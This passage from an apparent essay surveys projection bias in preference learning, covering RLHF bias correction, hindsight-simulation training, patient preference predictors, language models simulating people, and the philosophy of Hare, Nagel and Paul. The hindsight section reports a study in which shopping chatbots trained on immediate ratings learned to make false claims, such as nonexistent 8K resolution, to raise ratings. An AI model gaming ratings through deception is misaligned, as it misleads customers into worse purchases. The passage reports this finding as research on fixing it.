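*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models another human limit, the number of steps a person looks ahead, and lets it vary with the surrounding traffic. (The "state" in the title is the outside situation, not hunger or fatigue.) Compared with the standard method, this raised the accuracy of predicted moves from 0.549 to 0.647 for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 0.629 to 0.718 for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Better predictions don't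 show that the inferred rewards are right, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to models that predict behaviour perfectly. The rewards here were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from the model of how people plan.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to choices that look biased. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and the method lowers β for that choice accordingly. They tested it on questions with known right answers, using artificial training data in which the biased answer was chosen three times out of four. A model trained this way answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Models trained on the same data with a fixed β got under 2%, and the model before this training got 42.4%.

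The method worked only where the second model could detect the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for every bias it detected over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for those it detected less than 55% of the time. Projection bias would probably be hard to detect. A logical fallacy is visible in the answer, but a salad order for Tuesday looks normal. The order is biased only because the shopper has just had lunch, so the second model would need a record of when she last ate. Even with that record, if she always orders after lunch, giving those orders less weight doesn't reveal what she would have ordered when hungry.

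### Asking in the matching state

Asking about hungry evenings when people are hungry is simpler than correcting mismatched answers afterwards, and it needs far fewer people. The correction in the snack example divides a 14-point gap by 0.27, which magnifies the sampling error along with the gap. With 50 people in each group, the corrected estimate of hunger's effect would have a standard error of about 37 points, even if we knew α exactly. The estimate from the matching groups has a standard error of about 9 points. The researchers would have needed nearly twenty times as many people to get the same precision from corrected answers.

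People may sometimes predict themselves accurately if they have recently been through both states. In Zhang's second session, two days after the first, the gap between tired and fresh people's wage demands disappeared. Zhang concludes that most of the original gap came from not yet knowing how the work would feel. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's counting experiment, however, tired predictors misjudged fresh workers despite having just been fresh themselves. The two results may not conflict, because those predictors were guessing about other people, while Zhang's participants were setting wages for themselves.

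A system can't always ask people what they prefer while they are in the relevant state. It can wait until someone is hungry, but a thirty-year-old choosing a pension can't answer as a seventy-year-old.

### Asking after the consequences

Another remedy is to wait and ask people how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*, using shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer couldn't. When the researchers trained chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the ratings rose while customers made worse purchases. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. A customer who believed this would be pleased when giving the rating, and would be disappointed only after the television arrived.

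Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Because the simulation runs separately from the conversation, raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, even when the simulation is inaccurate.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the purchase met it. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

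| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the customers were mistaken about the televisions rather than their own tastes. The researchers assigned the requirements and kept them fixed, so nobody could mispredict what they would want.

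Simulated outcomes would do less to correct projection bias. A shopper who has just eaten can read that it is Tuesday evening, she is hungry and there is a salad on the table. She no longer has to predict her situation, but she still has to imagine being hungry, and her α still biases that. To remove the bias, the system would have to wait until Tuesday evening, when she is actually hungry.

Real hindsight has errors too. After the stew she is full again, and if she projects her present state onto the past as strongly as onto the future, she will rate the stew 6.4 instead of 10. The tired predictors in the counting experiment made a similar error when they underestimated fresh workers. It would be better to ask her during the meal.

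Hindsight also covers only what happened. People who bought nothing in the shopping study received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying a good television would not have received a lower rating for it. If the shopper eats salad on Tuesday, she may never find out how much more she would have enjoyed the stew.

When people are asked also matters. A new smoker may be pleased with the habit after a month and regret it after ten years. An early rating still includes a forecast of what hasn't happened yet, so it again mixes reward with anticipated reward. A late rating comes from someone whose tastes may have changed, perhaps because of the recommendation itself.

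For training, Liang and colleagues mostly used a language model in place of the human rater. A language model has no fullness of its own to project, but it still has to estimate how much more a hungry person enjoys stew than a full person does. If it learned that from what people say when they are full, it may have learned their α as well.

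## Can a system forecast a person's later wants better than the person can?

The shopper who has just eaten forecasts that Tuesday's stew will be worth 6.4 to her, but it will be worth 10. Suppose a meal-planning system has ratings from a thousand people who ate the same stew while hungry, and their average is 9. If the system forecasts 9 for her, it will be off by 1, while her own forecast is off by 3.6. Her fullness doesn't affect the system's forecast, which uses ratings from people who were in the state she has to imagine.

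Her brother likes stew less. It is worth 5 to him when he is hungry and −1 when he is full. With the same α of 0.4, he forecasts after lunch that it will be worth 2.6 when he is next hungry, which is too low by 2.4. The system forecasts 9, which is too high by 4. A person's error is α times the change in their taste, while the system's error is that person's distance from the average. Averages should therefore work well for states that change nearly everyone in the same way, such as thirst, and badly where people differ a lot.

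The system could also combine the two sources. Suppose other people rate the stew 2 when full and 9 when hungry, a rise of 7. Adding 7 to the brother's present −1 gives 6, which is closer to his later rating than either his forecast or the average.

All this assumes that people gave their ratings while hungry. If the system learned from orders placed after lunch, its average has the same bias as her own forecast. The people who gave ratings may also differ from the people whose wants the system is forecasting. For example, ratings of life on dialysis come only from patients who started it and lived long enough to be asked.

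### Forecasting snacks from other people's snacks

The Amsterdam snack study allows a rough comparison, although its purpose was different. Most people in all four groups took junk food on the day, so a system that had watched earlier groups would forecast junk food for everyone. Of the full people who ordered for a hungry afternoon, 56% ordered junk food and 88% took it. At least 32% must have switched, so at most 68% of the orders matched what people took. The same calculation for each group gives:

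| When ordering | At delivery | Own order right, at most | Forecast of junk food for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 86% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 60% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 68% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 56% | 70% |

The crude rule is more accurate than the orders in every group. But the orders were choices rather than predictions, and someone who orders an apple may expect to want crisps later.

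In the counting experiment, fresh workers predicted how many more rounds they would be willing to do when tired, and their predictions were too high by an average of 5.1 rounds. A system that forecast 20.4 rounds for everyone, the average for tired workers who had made no forecast, would have been only 3.4 rounds too high. But this compares only group averages, and a worker may know that she is more diligent than most, which is information the system would not have.

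### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

Doctors often need to know what an unconscious or severely confused patient would want. They usually ask a surrogate, a relative or friend who decides on the patient's behalf. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

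A figure like 68% means little without knowing how far people agree with each other. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered four choices about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, which sounds respectable. But anyone who had simply given every patient the most common answer would have done better on all four:

| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
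|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or an operation to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

(The last column follows from the study's counts, and the last row partly from its overall rate.)

The surrogates didn't know the most common answers, but a system trained on other patients would. The study's scores for agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

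Surrogates also rely on their own wishes, as the elderly couples in Moorman's study did. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* describes how people predict that others would take much the same risks as they would, but choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. A surrogate can therefore predict a person's choice correctly and still make a different one.

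It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit across the studies they examined. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, reports that discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies, of 50 and 60 pairs, in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes or had just heard the patient talk about values.

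### Patient preference predictors

If relatives do little better than the average answer, a computer could supply the average. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a single rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates scored above their usual 68%. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to decide which descriptions counted as hopeful.

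A patient preference predictor refines this idea by using facts about the patient. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained three models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another added the kind of information found in medical records, and the third added personal values. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, partners were right about 58% of the time, and age, sex and similar facts were more informative than values. Many partners said they didn't know, so the models may have done better partly because they always gave an answer.

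None of this shows that a system can forecast later wants, because the predictions were checked against what people said in advance about an imagined state. As Shalowitz and colleagues point out, nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. The designers of these tools mostly aren't trying to forecast later wants. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that surrogates should decide as the patient would if they had capacity, which ties the decision to what the patient valued when last able to choose.

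A patient's preferences about a future illness may differ from the preferences they will have once ill, which matters if they will wake up and live with the result. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to train predictors on large surveys about hypothetical medical scenarios. Healthy people rate life on dialysis lower than patients do, so a predictor that reproduced healthy people's answers perfectly would also rate it lower than patients do. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the same distinction between present and future preferences, and says that research has yet to show how AI compares with surrogates.

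In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose predicting each patient's preferences with a language model trained further on that patient's records, such as emails and posts. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly and in context. If they don't, the model can only predict what similar people want, even though its answers sound specific to the patient.

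The objection is strong when a patient has written plainly about ventilators. It is weaker when the evidence is hundreds of small clues that matter only in combination, because a reader can't easily weigh them all together. But old emails have the same limitation as surveys, since the patient wrote them while healthy.

### How much do ill people's wishes change?

The simplest forecast of what someone will want is what she wants now. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* shows that this forecast can be hard to improve on. Of 104 patients, 53% preferred life-prolonging care and the rest preferred comfort. Predicting that each patient would give the same answer a month later would have been right 81% of the time, while predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right only about half the time.

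To beat 81%, a system would have to predict which patients will change their minds and be right about more than half of those it picks. That would be difficult here, because patients' preferences changed in both directions and only one of the factors studied, how patients described their health, was linked to stable preferences.

Present preferences predict later ones less well over longer periods. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. The researchers name projection bias as one possible reason.

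Some of the apparent change in patients' wishes may be noise. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any single change, and studies that asked more often found more instability. If everyone's wishes were perfectly steady but each answer had a 10% chance of being a mistake, 18% of people would seem to have changed their wishes when asked twice, and 52% when asked seven times, the most in any of these studies.

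But some of these changes followed patients' circumstances, which noise wouldn't do. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to switch from prolonging life to improving its quality. Older people's wish for life-sustaining treatment also tends to dip just after a hospital stay and recover within months. A system could learn a pattern like that and warn a patient, two weeks after leaving hospital, that people in her position often feel differently a few months later. To show that the warning was useful, researchers would need to record her present preference, her own forecast and the system's forecast, then compare all three with what she wants months later. Neither the surrogate studies nor Starke's group did this.

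### Language models as stand-ins for one person

Researchers have also tested whether a language model can predict an individual's choices from a few examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In one experiment it reached 53% with five sample answers and 64% with ten, and further samples barely helped. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe such results of around 70% as predictions of average choices, from data in which people had similar preferences. They were unsure whether the models could predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ.

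*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney, then asked them to predict others. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to decide, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well. Newer models may do better, and so may models trained on a person's choices rather than shown them in a prompt.

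These tests treat a person's preferences as fixed. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often allow for change by weighting recent choices more heavily, or by learning sequences, such as what people tend to watch after their first few thrillers. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that predictions in advertising are more than 95% accurate in some cases. But if only 2% of people click on an advertisement, predicting that nobody will click is 98% accurate.

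Predicting the next click accurately is also weak evidence that a system can forecast later wants, because the user is usually in the same internal state as at the last click. A recommender that keeps recommending what the user likes today can score well for months, then fail when the user has a baby or gives up drinking. The informative test is on users whose tastes have changed, but even then the system may have caused the change it predicted.

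A language model could have its own projection bias, learned from what people write. One could check this by describing the same shopper twice, each time saying she will be hungry on Tuesday evening, and changing only whether she has just eaten when she asks. A good forecast for Tuesday would be the same both times. If the model forecasts 10 for the stew when she asks hungry and 6.4 when she asks full, its α is 0.4.

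That result would be a poor forecast of what the shopper later wants but an accurate simulation of her, because she would answer 6.4 herself while full. Scoring a model by how well it matches people's own statements will therefore favour one that has learned their bias. Researchers need to decide in advance whether they want the model to predict her answer or her later want, and test it against that.

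Language models can also differ from people in ways unrelated to projection. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose smaller, earlier rewards more often than people did. The models were more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly, such as German and Mandarin, so their forecasts might have depended on the language of the question.

### Knowing when to rely on the forecast

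Even an accurate system helps only if people can judge when to use it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine choices about money and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in the same problems, with a bonus for accurate predictions. GPT-4o's instructions contained nothing about the user's tastes.

| Problem | People chose | People expected the AI to choose | The AI chose |
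|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance to triple them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens needed in 60 days to give up 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues express this as a score from 0, for a prediction equal to the human average, to 1, for a correct one. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The measure is slightly generous, because it counts only distances. In the betting problem people expected the AI to bet more than they did, when it actually bet far less. (GPT-4o was also more patient than people, the opposite of the 2023 finding, so results about one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.)

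People also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. The effect was about as strong in frequent AI users as in other people, and it was similar in size when another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. Some of this may be reasonable, by Dawes's argument about predicting other people. But the AI's choice was the same whoever was predicting it, so people with unusual tastes made less accurate predictions when they used their own choices as a clue.

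He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this leads people to delegate too many decisions. Suppose the AI always does what suits the average user, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and her ideal. A user whose ideal is 2 units from the average loses 4 by delegating. If the effort of deciding for herself is equivalent to a loss of 2, she should decide for herself. But if she projects 40% of her difference onto the AI, she expects its choice to be only 1.2 units from her ideal, for a loss of 1.44, so she delegates. A user 3 units from the average, projecting the same share, expects to lose 3.24 by delegating, so she decides for herself. She ends up better off than the first user, losing 2 instead of 4.

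A better AI can make people worse off. Suppose its choices are 10 units from what everyone wants, people notice only a fifth of that distance, and the loss from delegating is the distance squared. People expect to lose 4 by delegating, so they decide for themselves and lose 2. If developers reduce the distance to 6, people expect to lose only 1.44, so they delegate and lose 36.

He and colleagues expect newer models to come closer to what people imagine, but they think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto the models. Their experiment covered only choices for people's present state. If people also project their temporary states onto an AI, the full shopper would expect a good meal-planning system to order salad for Tuesday. When it correctly orders stew, she may think it made a mistake and change the order.

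## Does fully understanding a future preference mean sharing it?

The shopper who has just eaten may correctly predict that she will want stew on Tuesday and still have no desire for it now. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that someone like her hasn't fully understood her own prediction. In his view, anyone who fully represents what it would be like to have a preference in some situation thereby acquires an equally strong present preference about what should happen in that situation.

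Hare needed this claim for his theory of ethics. He held that a moral judgement about one situation applies to every situation like it, including those in which the people involved have swapped places. So if I think I ought to do something to you, I have to ask what I want to happen in the case where it is done to me. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, warns that the phrase "being in somebody else's shoes" is misleading here, because one also has to take on the other person's body, character, beliefs and desires.

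### Hare's argument

Hare's example is a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park. The cyclist mildly dislikes the idea. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The motorist imagines being the cyclist, complete with the cyclist's dislike of having the bicycle moved.
2. To know what that dislike is like, he has to represent its pull as well as the fact that it exists.
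3. He thinks of the person in the imagined case as himself. Hare held that the word "I" does more than pick someone out. Calling a person "I" also expresses a concern that this person should get what he wants.
4. So the motorist now has an aversion, as strong as the cyclist's, to having the bicycle moved if he were the cyclist.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard called the principle behind the last step conditional reflection. Under this principle, a person who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have the same preference about that case, and just as strongly. The motorist can then decide as if both the car and the bicycle were his own. If he badly needs the space and the cyclist's dislike is mild, he should move the bicycle.

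The words "about that case" make the claim weaker than it first sounds. After lunch, the shopper only has to want to get stew on Tuesday, when she will be hungry. She doesn't have to feel hungry already. In Hare's terms, she gains a now-for-then preference that matches her then-for-then one. Elsewhere he made a stronger claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who doesn't feel a preference as intensely as the person who has it hasn't fully represented that person's situation.

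Even if the argument works, the new preference may have no effect on what anyone does. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher wants to cycle to work (strength 4), while two waiting students want him to drive (strengths 3 and 2). After imagining both students' positions, the teacher has a preference of strength 3 about the case in which he is the first student, and one of strength 2 about the case in which he is the second. But he is neither student, so cycling frustrates none of his preferences about his actual situation. Hare wanted the students' combined 5 to outweigh the teacher's 4, which requires a further step that makes the teacher want the same thing in all three cases. Philosophers disagree about what that step should be.

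The shopper doesn't have this problem, because Tuesday will actually come. If she prefers stew by then, having bought salad will frustrate that preference.

### Knowing without caring

People seem able to know about a preference and be indifferent to it. LibreTexts' *Enquiry VII* describes someone who faces severe pain in a week and doesn't mind, because he cares only about the present. The essay calls this state pathological but doesn't dispute that such people exist. If one of them knows exactly what the pain will be like, conditional reflection is false. Hare could reply that the man hasn't fully represented the pain, or that he doesn't really think of the person who will suffer next week as "I".

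The principle is most plausible for suffering. Hare distinguished suffering from pain, which a person may not mind if it is slight or if she has had certain brain surgery. Suffering includes a wish for it to stop, so anyone who imagines it without that wish has imagined something else. But representing a wish is different from having it. A historian can understand in detail what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without believing it. Hare needs to explain why wishes differ from beliefs in this respect, and he appeals to the special meaning of "I".

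People can also condemn a preference they expect to have. In Rabinowicz's example, a person knows that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist. Knowing this doesn't make him want now to cause pain in that case. A non-smoker might vividly imagine craving cigarettes and conclude that she wants her friends to refuse her one if she ever has that craving.

A defender of Hare could say that the person imagining the craving does come to want the cigarette, but that her concern for her health outweighs this desire. This reasonably describes some people, who feel the temptation even as they imagine it. It is hard to believe of the person imagining sadism, who may find no such desire in herself. Hare thought people couldn't keep this kind of critical distance from their own preferences, but Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, is unsure.

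Another defence is that a person who condemns a later preference no longer thinks of its owner as himself. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, might be an example. The Russian will inherit a fortune and fears that the money will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He can predict what the rich man will want, but he doesn't think of that man as himself. If we accept this defence, though, we learn very little from conditional reflection, because we would have to know which later preferences a person endorses before we could say which later people he thinks of as himself.

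The replies about "full" representation have the same weakness. If a person hasn't fully represented a preference until she shares it, no counterexample is possible, because anyone who doesn't share the preference hasn't fully represented it by definition. Hare thought the principle was true by virtue of the concepts involved, so he might have welcomed this. But he would only be denying that the shopper fully understands her future preference. She can still know what she will want, how much she will want it and what she will do about it, without wanting it now.

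It is also unclear what matching a preference's intensity would mean. As the encyclopedia's entry on Hare points out, people have many desires they don't feel. Suppose one person feels like going for a walk but stays at home for no particular reason, while another goes without having noticed any desire to. There may be no answer to whose preference was stronger, and so no fixed amount of feeling for an observer to reproduce.

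### A requirement of rationality?

Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality instead of a truth about concepts. People could then violate it, but they would be making a mistake. Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates a similar principle for beliefs can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Rabinowicz thinks there might be an argument like this for preferences too.

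Because she is full, the shopper might pay £1 to swap the stew in her basket for salad. On Tuesday she is hungry and pays £2 to swap back. She now has the stew she started with and is £3 poorer, and she could have predicted this.

Rabinowicz notes that such an argument can't support Hare's ethics, because it applies only to cases that might happen, and the motorist has no chance of turning into the cyclist. The shopper will very probably be hungry on Tuesday, so the argument could apply to her. But it doesn't show that she has to share her Tuesday preference, because she can avoid the loss by predicting the second swap and refusing the first, even if she still finds stew unappealing.

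### Do later reasons count now?

Thomas Nagel's account of prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) doesn't require anyone to share a later appetite. He argued that genuine reasons are timeless. If a trip to Italy next summer will give someone a reason to speak Italian there, it already gives her a reason to learn the language, whether or not she feels like it today. Likewise, the shopper's reason to eat stew on Tuesday gives her a reason to buy it now.

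Nagel argued against Hume's view that a person's reasons come from her current desires. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) describes the consequences Nagel found absurd. On Hume's view, the shopper might have no reason to prepare for a dinner she knows she will want, or might have a reason to prepare for one she knows she will have reason to refuse. She might also have a reason to do something today that she will have a reason to undo on Tuesday.

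Nagel accepted that if the shopper buys the stew, she must in some sense want to buy it. But he distinguished desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, from desires people have because they recognise a reason. If the thought of Tuesday's hunger moves her to buy stew, we can say she wants to provide for Tuesday. On Nagel's account, the thought explains both the purchase and the desire, so the desire adds nothing to the explanation.

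A Humean will ask why the same belief about Tuesday motivates one shopper but not another. The natural answer is that most people have a standing desire for their own future welfare, and the belief tells them how to satisfy it, much as a caterer's belief about what his guests want tells him how to earn his fee. Someone who lacks that desire can hold the same belief and have no motive to act on it. Nagel would say that this person fails to see the present as just one time among others. That may describe his failing well, but it doesn't explain how seeing the present that way would motivate him to go to the shop.

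MacIntosh defends the Humean side differently, arguing that Nagel exaggerates how badly a rational person's present and later values can conflict. Someone who wants A will usually do best at getting A by continuing to want it, so a rational person will keep that preference. But a man who wants to be attractive to women might do better if he stopped wanting it, because (in MacIntosh's example) the wish itself makes men unattractive. His present preference then gives him a reason to replace it. In both cases, the person has reason, given their present values, to keep or adopt the values they will have later. MacIntosh thinks that requiring any more prudence than this would fail to respect the reasons people have now.

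This argument works better for values than for appetites. MacIntosh assumes that a rational person's values respond to reasons, but the shopper will be hungry on Tuesday whatever she concludes today. Her hunger needn't serve any preference she has after lunch, so a Humean still has to rely on the shopper's general wish to look after herself.

### Experiences nobody can value in advance

Hare and Nagel both assumed that people can find out what they will want. L. A. Paul denies this for some of the most important decisions in life. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers a couple who are deciding whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. She argues that they can't choose rationally this way, whether they decide for or against having one.

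Paul's argument starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but when she leaves the room she learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she can't know how much the experience will be worth to her.

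Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having had it. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, for instance by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both. The standard way to make a decision is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. On Paul's account, a prospective parent can't do this because much of the value of having a child depends on an experience she can't yet imagine. She may have other reasons, such as wanting to pass on her genes, but the experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh them.

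In an earlier version of her argument, *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) said that decision theory itself can handle this choice, provided people stop deciding by imagining what having a child would be like. Most of her critics recommend other ways of deciding.

### Learning the value from other people

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, agree that people can't know beforehand what a transformative experience is like, but deny that this prevents them from estimating its value. Nearly everyone can tell that a year of solitary confinement would be bad, though few people know what it is like.

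They imagine that Mary hears of a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. It is free, it offers an experience that almost nobody has had, and all of its thousands of customers say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would be rational for her to go in. When reports are mixed, she can weight each outcome by how often people report it. Suppose half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half feel slightly sick. If Mary values the pleasure at 10 and the sickness at −6, trying it has an expected value of 2.

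Dougherty and colleagues also point out that Paul's argument would make hardly any decision rational, because almost every decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience. For example, if Mary accepts a date, there is a small chance that she will eventually become a parent. If she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't work out the value of the date either.

Other critics say that parenthood isn't as unfamiliar as Paul claims. According to Sharadin (2015), it involves being short of sleep and money, which many childless people have experienced. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience" (2025)*, a statistician's reply, adds that many people have helped to bring up younger relatives, and that anyone deciding on a second child has already had a first. Paul answers this kind of argument by saying that parenthood isn't transformative for someone whose earlier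 experience was similar enough. This is consistent, but it makes her conclusion apply to fewer people.

Anyone using statistics about other people has to choose which people to count. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance of describing it that way is 50%, but she can estimate it. Suppose a fifth of women decline, which means 60% of the others describe birth as miraculous. If she thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline, she should put her chance at 35%. Unmeasured differences may also be relevant, so she has good reason to be unsure of the 35%, but she needs only an estimate to decide.

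Richard Pettigrew applies the same method to changes in preference. If 95% of new parents came to wish they were childless, a couple could estimate a 95% chance that they would too. They would still have to decide how much weight to give their current preferences.

Paul replies that a couple who choose this way aren't choosing on the basis of what parenthood would be like for them. She thinks such a personal choice should be authentic, which requires the couple to assign the value themselves by imagining the outcome. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that on Paul's view the choice would be inauthentic even if they knew the correct value without imagining anything. The original complaint was that people can't know the value, but the new one is that they have to find it out in a particular way. Someone who cares more about having a good life than about how she chose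 it could reasonably ignore the new complaint.

Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes as well as about familiar ones. But people are bad at imagining even something as familiar as hunger, so their predictions about transformative outcomes may still be poor.

A different reply uses a higher-order preference, which is a preference about what preferences or experiences to have. A woman might want to become someone who loves a child, whatever that turns out to be like. She already has this preference, so she doesn't need to imagine parenthood to know about it. Paul's own solution is similar. She suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like, whether good or bad.

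Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh every other reason, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Wanting to discover something new also doesn't help a person choose between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and joining a religious order.

### Where the positions differ

| | Can she predict the later preference without sharing it? | Does the prediction count in her choice now? | Does she have to share the preference? |
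|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Not if she fully understands it | Yes, through the preference she acquires | Yes, as a wish about that later case |
| Nagel | Yes | Yes, because the later reason is already a reason | No |
| Humeans | Yes | Only if it serves something she wants now | No |
| Paul, on new kinds of experience | Not by imagining it | Not authentically, if it comes from other people | She can't fully do so until she has had the experience |
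| Dougherty and colleagues | Yes, from other people's reports | Yes | No |

The positions in the first three rows differ over how to explain the man who is indifferent to next week's pain. Suppose he could prevent the pain with a phone call but doesn't bother. Hare would say the man doesn't fully understand what is coming. Nagel would say he understands it and is being irrational. A Humean could say he understands it and is making no mistake in reasoning, but lacks a desire that nearly everyone else has. All three can agree on everything the man says and does, so it is hard to see what observation would settle their disagreement.

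### Simulation and theory

Some of this disagreement arises because there are two ways to work out what someone will want. One is simulation, in which a person imagines being in the situation and notices what she feels. The other is theory, in which she reasons from general knowledge, such as the fact that hungry people prefer filling food. Hare and Paul both mean simulation when they write about understanding a preference. Dougherty and colleagues rely mostly on theory.

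Simulating a future preference can produce some of the motivation as well as the forecast. If the shopper imagines Tuesday's hunger well enough, she may begin to want the stew. But she has to use her current feelings to simulate Tuesday's, and after lunch she isn't hungry. David Velleman distinguishes imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz from imagining being Napoleon. Paul similarly distinguishes projecting one's present self into a future scene from taking up the future self's point of view. People often do the first when they are attempting the second, as when the shopper imagines Tuesday's meal as if she would still be full.

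Theory doesn't depend on how the person using it feels. Someone who has never been hungry could use it to predict what hungry people order. It can also correct mistakes that look like failures of imagination. In Nomy Arpaly's example, if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. Most people have never thought of this, but they can work it out without having had a giraffe's experiences. Theory doesn't supply motivation, however, so someone who uses it needs a reason to act on the result, whether that is Nagel's timeless reason or a Humean's wish to look after herself.

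People can predict a future preference partly by feeling it and partly by calculation. With her α of 0.4, the shopper who imagines Tuesday's dinner feels only 2.8 of the 6 units by which she will prefer stew to salad. If she has learned how much being full distorts what she imagines, she can work out the missing 3.2. She then knows exactly how strong her preference will be, but she still feels less than half of it, so by Hare's stricter standard she hasn't fully understood it.

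## Which of a person's changing preferences should a system serve?

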